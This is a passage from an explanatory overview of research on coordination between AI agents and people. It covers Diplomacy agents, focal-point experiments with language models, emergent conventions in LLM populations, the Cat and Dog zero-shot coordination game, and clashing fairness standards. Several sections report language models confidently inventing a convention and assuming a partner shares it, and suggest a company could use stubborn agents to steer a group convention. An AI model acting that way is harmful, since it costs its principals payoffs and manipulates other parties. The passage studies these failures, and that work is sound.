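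On the unmarked road, this penalty can decide which side the cars choose. Suppose people keep left 90% of the time and both cars train with the penalty. If λ is 0.5, the only equilibrium is for each car to keep left about 98% of the time. If λ is 0.1, keeping right is also an equilibrium, and cars that started on the right would stay there. The penalty rules out keeping right only when λ is above roughly 0.18. A very large λ makes the cars copy people exactly, so each would keep right 10% of the time and they would sometimes crash.

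Bakhtin and colleagues used a range of λ values instead of a single one. Their agent, Diplodocus, plans as though some players stay close to human habits and others depart from them more readily for a gain. It then chooses its own move with a small λ, so it can expect other players to act like people without copying human mistakes itself.

Two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents played a total of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people did not know which player was the agent. The ranks below are among the 43 participants, human or AI, who played at least five games.

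| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| Agent trained only to beat imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus was better than the best people or the third agent. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much clearer. DORA's method had produced an agent that beat leading players at the two-player version, but DORA scored slightly less than an equal share against six people.

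Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. They criticised DORA for starting needless fights and cooperating badly. Each chose one of the Diplodocus agents as their preferred partner, and two praised Diplodocus-Low for signalling alliances through support orders, much as people do. The experts disagreed about its strength, with one calling it exceptional and another calling it very weak.

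### Whose conventions the agents learn

Human data can help separately trained agents coordinate with each other as well as with people. If two developers used the same recorded games and a strong enough penalty, their agents would probably learn compatible conventions even if the developers never spoke. Different data could teach the agents incompatible conventions, as with the two copies of GPT-3.5 that learned American and Indian driving rules. Language models also learn many human conventions from text without such a penalty.

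An agent trained this way should play well with people who resemble those in its data. The players in the Diplomacy tournament came from mailing lists and a website for the game, so they probably shared many habits with the players in the recorded games. The result is weaker evidence of how Diplodocus would do with people who had learned the game elsewhere.

The agents can also learn conventions that serve people badly. If the people in the data mostly hunt hare, a strong penalty will keep the agents hunting hare, although both would get more from hunting stag. If most recorded pairs in the concert game went to Bach, perhaps because the friends who preferred Bach were more stubborn, agents trained on those records will tend to go to Bach too. The principal who prefers Stravinsky will then get 1 instead of 2, even if they had no part in the recorded games.

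## Language models looking for focal points

Companies train language models separately, but on much of the same text. The same option might therefore stand out to two models, leading both to choose it without any agreement between their developers. People often coordinate this way, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He called an option that stands out to everyone a focal point.

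### Schelling's idea

*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) retells one of Schelling's examples, in which two army commanders each want to halt their advance without a battle. They cannot talk, and many borders would be acceptable as long as both stop at the same one. If a river runs between them, each can expect the other to stop there. The river may leave one army with less land, but Schelling thought its commander would have to accept this because he could not expect the enemy to stop anywhere else.

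Focal points can come from payoffs, such as an equal split, or from labels, such as the names of the options. Isoni and colleagues consider labels the cleaner test of focal points, since people may choose an equal split only because they like fairness. Harsanyi and Selten's theory does not use labels.

Labels can also affect who gains. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, two players faced a version of the concert game in which each equilibrium gave one player 600 points and the other 200. They reached the row player's preferred equilibrium in 19% of cases, but in 62% when the row player moved first, even though the column player could not see the move. The order did not change the payoffs, but it gave both players a reason to expect the same outcome.

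Some cues of this kind, such as a partner's gender, lead to unfair outcomes. Håkan Holm found in 2000 that Swedish students insisted on their own favourite more often when they believed their partner was a woman. This helped a man and a woman to coordinate, usually on the man's favourite, but made two women more likely to fail to coordinate.

### Levels of reasoning and team reasoning

One explanation of focal points is that people reason in levels about the other player. A level-0 player chooses by instinct, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. Cognitive hierarchy theory assumes that a population mixes these levels. In a pure coordination game the best reply is to copy the partner, so players at every level above 0 choose whatever they think people pick by instinct.

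In team reasoning, each player asks which rule would work best if both followed it, and then follows that rule. A good rule identifies exactly one option, even if nobody would pick that option for its own sake.

Suppose two people must choose the same place from Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Someone who reasons in levels will choose Florida if most people think of it first. A team reasoner may choose Ontario, because it is the only one outside the United States.

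*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) compared the two explanations in two experiments. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so people seem to use both.

### What ten cents can do

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested whether a label still works when the players prefer different equilibria. Students chose X or Y and earned money only if their partner chose the same letter. In the basic version, each earned $5 for a match on either letter. In the other versions, one player earned extra if both chose X, and the other earned the same extra if both chose Y. The answer sheets in the study's web appendix show both players' payoffs beside each letter, so everybody could see the conflict. Isoni and colleagues report the results:

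| Payoffs for a match | Players who chose X | Chance that two random players match |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

An extra ten cents was enough to lower the students' matching rate to 38%, below the 50% they would have expected from tossing coins. The students earned about $1.92 each on average, while two players who both chose X would have earned $5 and $5.10.

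The reason players failed to coordinate changed with the size of the payoff difference. The percentages for the ten-cent game imply that only about a quarter of the players favoured by X chose it, compared with about three quarters of the others, so most players chose the option that favoured their partner. When the difference was $1 or $5, most players in both roles chose the option that favoured themselves.

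Crawford and colleagues used a model of reasoning in levels, which can produce this reversal. Suppose a player expects the partner to choose the partner's own favourite 52% of the time. Giving way is then worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60. Insisting is worth 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45 in the ten-cent game but 0.48 × $6 = $2.88 in the one-dollar game. The player therefore gives way in the ten-cent game and insists in the one-dollar game. If the partner reasons in the same way, they choose different letters in both games.

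In *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015), larger prizes made people coordinate on the salient label more often when payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal. In Cooper's experiment, the row player's head start helped players coordinate even though their interests conflicted much more. When interests conflict, a cue that singles out a player may work better than one that singles out an option, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

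### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, put the same questions to more than 20 language models. Each experiment had 14 questions, with a short list of options for each question, and three sets of instructions. Under "pick", participants chose whatever they liked. Under "guess", they guessed a partner's choice, and under "coordinate", both partners tried to make the same choice.

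The researchers measured success with the coordination index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer. If n participants answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, then

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose ten people choose among five options, and six choose Saturday night, three Friday lunchtime and one Monday morning. The index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 0.4. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised score of 2, so they match twice as often as they would by choosing at random. With five options, the highest possible score is 5.

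The table gives the average normalised scores for people and for two families of open models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Each family's score comes from the combined answers of its large models.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
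| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' biggest lead over people was under "pick", where nobody was trying to match. Related models tend to give similar answers whatever the instructions, while people's tastes differ. People gained much more from trying to coordinate, with scores rising from "pick" to "coordinate" by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, compared with 0.15 to 0.29 for the two model families.

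Similarity helps less when the models come from different developers. Aharon and colleagues also pooled the answers of seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. The pooled models remained competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people clearly did better in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". Pooling models from a single family raised the scores substantially. The researchers write that people still beat single families in Nottingham, but in the averages for Llama and Qwen, people beat only Qwen, only under "coordinate", and only slightly.

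The models did not reliably converge on the answers most people chose. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from five times of the week, while the models split between two answers. From the list with Florida and Ontario, people mostly chose Florida, as reasoning in levels would predict, while the models tended to choose whichever place came first. From the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

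The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve the results and sometimes made them worse. The larger model often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option in the list, which helped little because the researchers had shuffled the options.

### Telling the models where they are

The short "culture" prompt helped much more. It told the models that they and their partner were both from Nottingham, or both from Amsterdam, and asked them to choose as people from that city would. With this prompt, the pooled models matched or beat people in both cities. On the question about times of the week, they nearly always chose Saturday night, so their score under "coordinate" reached 4.74 out of 5.

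The prompt did not help with the list of places. A different prompt, which recommended the option most unlike the others, led the models to choose Ontario almost every time under some instructions. Under the "coordinate" instruction they scored 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But people had coordinated on Florida, so a model that chose Ontario would usually have failed to match a human partner, much as agents from different self-play runs fail to coordinate with each other.

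Aharon and colleagues tested mixed groups by combining people's answers with those of the larger GPT-oss model. Under "coordinate", adding the model lowered people's score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The Nottingham group therefore scored about 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. If half of its members were people, then a quarter of the possible pairs were two people, a quarter were two runs of the model, and half were one of each. Even if the model matched itself only as often as chance, the mixed pairs can have scored no more than about

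(1.31 − 0.25 × 2.18 − 0.25 × 1) / 0.5 = 1.03

A person and the model matched about as often as, or less often than, two people choosing at random. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because its instructions said its partner was another language model. The culture prompt, which described a human partner, reduced the losses to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

### The Bargaining Table

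The same researchers also tested the Bargaining Table, a game in which the players' interests conflict. A blue player and an orange player each have a square on a nine-by-nine board with several discs on it. Without communicating, each assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose gets its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of that value.

Any division the players agree on is an equilibrium, so a board with five discs has 2⁵ = 32 equilibria, from all for blue to all for orange. Distance does not affect the payoffs, but giving each disc to the nearer player is an obvious rule. The American Economic Association describes a related experiment in which the positions of discs seemed to influence how people divided them, even though they were irrelevant to the rules.

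An earlier study recorded the choices of 93 university students and tested several simple programs against those choices. The table shows total points over ten boards when different players take the blue side against the same choices.

| Blue player | Blue's points | Orange students' points |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| Program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 |
| Program that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 |
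| Program that adapts to the opponent | 36.1 | 16.0 |
| Language model | 29.1 | 31.7 |

The language model behaved much like the program that chooses by distance. Both sides did better than when students played each other, and the students finished with slightly more points than the model. On the orange side, the model scored 33.6 points and the students scored 27.7.

A principal who cared only about points would have preferred the greedy program, which earned 8.4 more points than the model when playing blue. But the students had made their choices in advance, so they could not respond to it. Two greedy programs paired with each other would disagree about every disc and lose 20.8 points each.

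Model size mainly affected the partner's score. Without special instructions, the smaller and larger GPT-oss models both averaged 28.5 points as blue, while the students got 18.8 with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. More reasoning again made no consistent difference. When the researchers told the larger model to maximise its own payoff, its average fell to 27.3.

### Conventions that form through repeated contact

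Agents that meet repeatedly can develop a convention even if no option stands out at first. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied groups of 24 copies of one language model. A program paired the agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five games, but its instructions did not mention the rest of the group.

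At first, different pairs matched on different letters. Agents usually repeated a letter that had just worked and switched to their partner's letter after a failure. Once a letter became slightly more common, the agents using it matched more often, so others adopted it too. With each of the four models tested, groups settled on a single letter, and with three of the models they did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. The process resembles self-play on the unmarked road, except that only the record in the prompt changed, not the models' weights.

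Some letters won more often than others. When the whole alphabet was available, groups always settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. But groups could also favour a letter that individuals did not. In a version with only Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, too close to half to show a preference, then 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third.

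The imbalance came largely from agents that had failed twice. Those that had tried M and then Q chose M next with probability 0.85, while those that had tried Q and then M chose Q next with probability only 0.45. M therefore became more common, which made it more successful, and groups tended to settle on it. A developer who tested only an agent's first choice would have found no preference.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. The share of these agents needed to change the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group was using. In the 48-member Llama 3 groups, 2% is a single agent. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter even without such agents. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

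Nobody gained from these changes, because all the letters were equally good. If the same thing happened in the concert game, a company could use a few stubborn agents to move everyone to the equilibrium it preferred.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the simulation's code made agreement almost inevitable, because after a match it removed every other letter from the agent's stored list. They also suspect that the models had been trained on texts about such games and were reproducing the published results. When they showed 14 models the instructions, most identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, but fewer predicted that the players would settle on one convention.

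*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) answers that the updating rule is a standard part of the naming game. It also points out that repeating a successful letter does not explain agreement across a group, because if every pair stuck to the first letter that worked, different pairs would stay on different letters. In the paper's tests, the models all believed they were playing against one opponent, so they were probably not following a published script about populations.

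This answer is convincing for the differences between letters and for the committed minorities, since knowing the game would not lead a model to prefer M or to give up a convention that works. It is less convincing for agreement itself, which could owe a lot to the models knowing to repeat successes and adjust after failures. For someone who relies on such agents, it matters more that each group contained copies of a single model, and Flint Ashery and colleagues left groups of different models to future work. Whether the agents coordinate because they have read about coordination may not matter to that person.

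### Shared text and separate developers

Models from different developers probably share many associations. In nearly any large collection of English text, Saturday night is the usual time to go out and A is the first letter of the alphabet. When one option stands out this clearly, training on similar text may be enough for two models to coordinate the first time they interact.

But the same text can give models reasons to choose different options. The year 2000 is a round number, for example, and 1979 is prime. GPT-oss, when given the culture prompt and told to reason at length, often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. A model can learn all three facts and still be unable to predict which one its partner will act on. The partner's choice may depend on its later training, its prompt or how much it reasons, and these differ between developers. Aharon and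 colleagues show formally that when two players rank the equilibria differently by how much they stand out, they may share no focal point.

A model also can't learn from shared text in what order its partner sees the options, and shared text helps little when no option stands out. Even a clear focal point may fail when the payoffs are unequal, as it did for the students who could earn an extra ten cents. The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions always gave both partners equal payoffs, and the Bargaining Table paired models with people, so neither test shows how models from different developers would handle such a conflict. If they did coordinate, they might do so through habits found in human writing, such as deferring to whoever moves first or expecting women to give way. The same principals could then repeatedly get the smaller payoff, even though no developer chose that outcome.

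## Language models in the Cat and Dog game

When two models give different answers to a focal-point question, they only miss out on the prize. In many other situations, a wrong guess about a partner's convention does real harm, and there is a safer option that works without a shared convention. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that leading language models often fail to choose the safer option when they have no good reason to expect a shared convention.

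### A lamp, a wall and two animals

The main test is a game that Hu and colleagues devised for their work on off-belief learning, in which two players, Alice and Bob, always get the same score. Alice sees a cat or a dog, chosen at random, while a wall hides it from Bob. She then makes one move. She can turn on a lamp on Bob's side or leave it off, neither of which gains or loses points. She can also remove the wall, which loses the pair 5 points, or stop the game, which earns them 1. Unless she stops the game, Bob then either names the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or stops for half a point.

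The lamp allows two codes, since "on" can mean cat or dog. Players who follow the same code earn 10 every time. If they follow opposite codes, Bob always names the wrong animal and they lose 10. Players who haven't agreed on a code are as likely to choose opposite codes as the same one, so they average 0 with the lamp. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, provided Bob names the animal he can see.

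If Alice thinks that Bob shares her code with probability p, using the lamp is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than 5 only if p is above 3/4, the same confidence a hunter needs to go after the stag when a hare is worth 3. Alice's problem is harder than the hunter's because two codes pay equally well, so she cannot use the payoffs to choose between them.

Hu and colleagues' self-play agents scored 10 in about half of their pairings with agents from other training runs and −10 in the rest. Their agents trained with off-belief learning removed the wall and scored 5.

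### Programs that work only with themselves

Hayler and colleagues used language models as two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules, its role and the game so far, and chooses a move. A code agent reads only the rules and writes a program that covers both roles. In the prompts, the researchers told both kinds of agent that partners would be independent, and warned code agents that incompatible conventions often cause failures.

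Five models each wrote six programs. The table shows their average scores in Cat and Dog.

| Model | Program paired with itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
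| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

The same-model scores are rough because each comes from only three pairs of programs, but the overall pattern is clear. Nearly every program worked when paired with itself, while pairs of programs written by different models did about as well as players who choose codes at random.

Many programs based their code on the order of the words. Some treated "cat" and "on" as the first items in their lists and paired them. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which puts "off" first and pairs it with "cat". Alphabetical order would not give the same code to agents that read the rules in different languages, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

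### Two codes that both seemed natural

In one game between text agents, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code and that removing the wall would guarantee 5 points. It still chose the lamp, arguing that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" should mean cat. GPT-5.2 compared the lamp to a warning and concluded that "on" naturally meant dog. It did not consider stopping, and the pair lost 10 points. Both arguments could explain a convention that already existed, but they give little reason to expect a stranger to follow it.

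Text agents were also put in the same situation 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the lamp whichever animal they saw, so Bob could not infer the animal from the lamp. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases and mostly turned on the lamp in the others. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played best. As Alice they nearly always removed the wall, and as Bob they stopped when the lamp was their only evidence.

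A text agent probably lights the lamp for both animals because it invents a code for the one animal it sees. If it sees a cat, it can reason that "on" means cat, and if it sees a dog, that "on" means dog. A code agent must write down what Alice does in both cases, so it is less likely to make this mistake. This would explain why Grok 4.1 Fast scored 10 with itself as a code agent but averaged −0.75 as a text agent.

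The researchers then told the text agents that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a stable code could have used this information to earn 10 every time. But GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases and otherwise lit the lamp for both animals. The two smaller models, which had removed the wall more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog, now did so about 50% of the time. The models used the lamp more, but their signals were no more informative.

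Rewording the game without changing the payoffs also affected play. GPT models removed the wall more often when the signals were a red light and a blue light, and Qwen3-14B stopped the game more often when the rules were in German.

### Nine small games

Cat and Dog is one of nine games in the study. The table shows the code agents' average scores, which are not comparable between games.

| Game | What the players must do | Program paired with itself | With programs by other models |
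|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal the animal or pay to show it | 9.8 | −0.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play ten rounds of a similar game with levers | 96.3 | 25.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions with permuted signals | Do the same when Alice cannot see which signal her button sends | 73.4 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card when only one code always earns 10 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card when two codes always earn 10 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
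| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that breaks if both stay on it too long | −184.6 | −146.9 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Change places through a gap wide enough for one | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Matrix Game | Choose a matching row and column in a large grid | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Permuted Levers | Pull the same lever when each player sees different numbers | 4.6 | 5.5 |

The Narrow Tunnel is much like the lane where the Alder and Birch cars met. A program written by GPT-5.2 gave priority to the player heading right, while one written by Claude Opus 4.5 made that player wait. If a player heading right follows Claude's rule and a player heading left follows GPT's, both players wait.

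The two versions of Tiny Hanabi show how labels can help or hurt. The first player has card 1 or card 2 and can play A, B or C. In the fixed version, B is a safe choice worth 8, and two codes always earn 10: A for card 1 and C for card 2, or the reverse. Most programs used the first code, which follows the order of the letters and numbers, so programs by different models averaged 9.5. Methods that ignore labels would get 8. In the original version, only the reverse code always earns 10. Some programs found it while others followed the alphabet, and the average was only 6.5.

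In a separate game, the players had to choose the same lever. One lever had a payoff of 1.01, and another had a slightly lower payoff but was marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro always chose the 1.01 lever, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its programs, and the other models alternated. Payoff dominance favours the 1.01 lever because both players earn more from it, but the arrow is an obvious focal point. Either rule would have let the players coordinate if every model had used it.

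Text agents did better when the labels had a plain meaning. In Hint–Guess, one player shows a card to help the other pick a target card. Text agents from different companies matched human scores, mostly by showing the card that resembled the target. Code agents did poorly because they sorted the cards and built elaborate codes from their positions.

Text agents also failed in a small version of Hanabi with nine cards to play. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that pointed to a useful card and a useless one. GPT-5.2 treated hints as pointing only to playable cards, so it played the useless one and ended the game with a score of 0.

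These results seem to conflict with those of Chirra and colleagues, whose language models wrote programs that coordinated very well in Overcooked V2. But the cooks in Overcooked can watch each other and adjust over a long game, while Alice and Bob get one move each. Hayler and colleagues also did not test Claude Fable 5.1, the model whose programs scored best in Overcooked.

### Newer models and more reasoning

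Hayler and colleagues also tested three newer text agents as Alice, letting them reason for different amounts of time. The table shows how often the agents removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning greatly improved Claude's choices but made little difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-5.6 Sol also removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had relied on the lamp, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro must have removed the wall in all twenty of its games as Alice, because it scored exactly 5 in each.

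The average score of GPT-5 mini, one of the smaller models, fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort. The researchers found that the extra reasoning made the model more likely to invent a convention and treat it as shared with its partner. They report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores varied too much to show a clear trend.

### A shared text of principles

Hayler and colleagues adapted Hu and colleagues' shared learning rule to language models by putting the same short text of general principles in every agent's prompt. They call such a text a coordination-friendly definition.

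Under the handwritten version, an agent must avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. It checks whether an equivalent code could replace the one it plans to use, and whether two similar players could swap roles. In Cat and Dog, "on means dog" could replace "on means cat", so the agent removes the wall instead of using the lamp.

In Cat and Dog, four language models from different companies played in every pairing, including with copies of themselves. They averaged 3.3 points without the text in their prompt and scored 5 in every game with it. When the prompt instead contained worked examples from three other games, the average was 4.3 and some pairs still lost points. Each pairing played only five games, so the benefit of the examples is uncertain.

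The results in the other games were less encouraging. The next table shows average scores for text agents playing with their own copies.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without the text | Grok 4.1 Fast, with it | GPT-5.2, without the text | GPT-5.2, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 95.80 | 50.00 | 82.71 | 50.00 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions with permuted signals | 82.01 | 49.64 | 76.95 | 49.91 |
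| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 | 8.22 | 8.92 | 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 7.80 | 7.78 | 7.88 | 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.69 | −15.86 | −13.00 | −13.72 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −5.58 | −5.94 | −8.92 | −8.38 |
| Matrix Game | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Permuted Levers | 6.08 | 6.28 | 7.24 | 6.88 |

Hayler and colleagues emphasise that serious failures became less common in six of the nine games for Grok and five for GPT-5.2. But those games include both versions of Ad-Hoc Conventions, where the text lowered the agents' scores by between 27 and 46 points. A game there counts as a failure only if the pair scores 49.5 or less. Agents that spend points to reveal the correct lever in all ten rounds score 50, so they never fail by this measure, however much more they could have scored.

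The agents could have formed a convention safely. In one program by Gemini 3 Pro, Alice sent a signal in the first round while Bob stopped for half a point. Bob then saw which lever had been correct and learned what the signal meant, so he could earn 10 points in each of the remaining nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. The handwritten text discourages this plan because Alice could just as well have started with the opposite code. Off-belief learning, which treats past signals as random, would have the same problem.

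The text also gives poor guidance when the players need different roles. On the Brittle Bridge, it stopped Grok's worst crashes, but the share of failed games rose from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other to go first. The text can even break a working convention. When code agents used it in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the average score when different models played together fell from 9.5 to 7.1, below the 8 they could have scored by making the safe choice.

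The researchers think it is better to be too cautious than to rely on arbitrary conventions. This is right for a single game of Cat and Dog with a stranger, but in a long game an early mistake may do little harm and teach the players a useful code.

Hayler and colleagues also ran an automated search for a better text. GPT-5.4 proposed changes, such as adding, removing or rewording a principle. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs, a second model revised them to follow each text, and the search scored the text by how well the revised programs worked together in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The winning text is about a third as long as the handwritten one. It favours actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations, and warns against those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason.

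This version improved Grok's results as a text agent more than the handwritten version did, although the search had used only code agents. Pairs of programs written by different models improved modestly, while pairs written by the same model showed no general improvement. Neither text raised scores in the small version of Hanabi.

### Why the focal-point results look better

Other studies found language models much better at coordinating. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a number. When the instructions rewarded matching answers, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time and two people 31%. Without that reward, the rates were 58% and 14%, so much of the models' agreement came from already giving similar answers. The models also changed their answers when matching was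 rewarded, with the number 1 rising from 5.8% of their answers to 78.8%.

The difference from Cat and Dog arises partly because a good result there requires a higher match rate. The Llama models that beat people in the Nottingham test by Aharon and colleagues averaged a normalised score of 2.5, which is equivalent to matching only half the time with five options. In Cat and Dog, a code that matched half the time would earn nothing on average. Even a 72% match rate would earn only 20 × 0.72 − 10 = 4.4, less than removing the wall, so a model that is good at finding focal points can still be wrong to rely on one.

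The tasks also require different kinds of agreement. To match on a city, two models only need to think of the same city, whereas Alice and Bob need to pair lamp states with animals in the same way. The words "on", "off", "cat" and "dog" fit both possible codes. When labels clearly favoured one code, as in Tiny Hanabi Fixed, Hayler and colleagues' models coordinated well too.

Ballestero and colleagues found less agreement between different models than between copies of the same model, and Hayler and colleagues found the same for programs in Cat and Dog. In the naming questions, telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect on how often their answers matched. Unjustified confidence led a model to give up a safe option in Cat and Dog, but the naming questions offered no such option.

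Similar habits become a disadvantage when agents must act differently. Ballestero and colleagues also rewarded players for giving different answers. Two copies of a model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Agents in a narrow tunnel face a related problem, because one must go while the other waits. Two copies that reason alike may keep making the same move unless both can see something that distinguishes them.

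## Agents trained to different standards of fairness

In Cat and Dog, both players always get the same score, so they have nothing to divide. In many other situations, the possible agreements split the gains differently, and each principal has a good reason to prefer a different one. Two developers may each train an agent to be fair by a standard that most people would accept, but the agents may still be unable to work together.

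### Choosing an agent as a move in a game

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats the release of an AI agent as a move in a game between principals. Each principal chooses a learning algorithm, all of them release their agents at the same time, and the agents then act on their behalf indefinitely. Write σᵢ for principal i's algorithm, σ₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and Vᵢ for the total reward that principal i receives. The algorithms are in equilibrium if, for every principal i and every alternative σᵢ′,

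Vᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ)

No principal would gain by sending a different agent. Clifton assumes that each agent pursues exactly what its principal values, so any failure comes from a mismatch between the agents.

Ideally, the result would also be the best one according to some welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes by combining the players' payoffs. Principals who agreed on such a rule and released agents in equilibrium would have a fair, self-enforcing deal. But many combinations of agents can meet both conditions, and an agent from one combination may do very badly with an agent from another.

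### An unequal game of Chicken

Clifton's example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can drive on or give way. The worst outcome is a crash, which happens if both drive on. The averages he reports imply that player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1 when only player 1 drives on, and that player 1 gets −1.5 and player 2 gets 2 when only player 2 does.

If they play repeatedly, they could simply take turns. Player 1 then averages (5 − 1.5)/2 = 1.75 and player 2 averages (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5. They could also aim for equal payoffs, which requires player 2 to drive on twelve times for every seven times that player 1 does:

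- Player 1: (7 × 5 − 12 × 1.5)/19 = 17/19, or about 0.9
- Player 2: (12 × 2 − 7 × 1)/19 = 17/19, or about 0.9

Equal turns and equal payoffs are both familiar ideas of fairness, but player 1's principal does better with equal turns and player 2's does better with equal payoffs. Clifton adds that player 2 might demand even more, because it can hurt player 1 more than player 1 can hurt it. Player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to −1.5 by always driving on, while player 1 can hold player 2's only to −1.

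Many standards of fairness are compatible with equilibrium, so equilibrium alone does not decide between them. According to a group of results called the folk theorem, players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any division in which each gets at least as much as it could secure alone. They agree on a schedule, and if one departs from it, the other responds with a long run of bad outcomes, so departing is unprofitable. In Clifton's game, this threat can support equal turns, equal payoffs and many other schedules, including some very lopsided ones.

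Suppose that agent 1 learned to take equal turns and agent 2 learned to equalise payoffs. In 38 rounds, agent 1 plans to drive on 19 times and agent 2 plans to drive on 24 times. These add up to 43, so they must crash at least five times, however well their schedules fit. If the timing is unrelated, they crash about twelve times. The threats that supported each schedule then cause more crashes, because each agent treats its partner's driving on out of turn as cheating and starts to punish it, so both keep driving on.

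If each agent had learned the standard that favours the other player, agent 1 would drive on 14 times and agent 2 would drive on 19 times. They could then avoid crashing, but both would give way in at least five rounds.

### What three welfare functions choose

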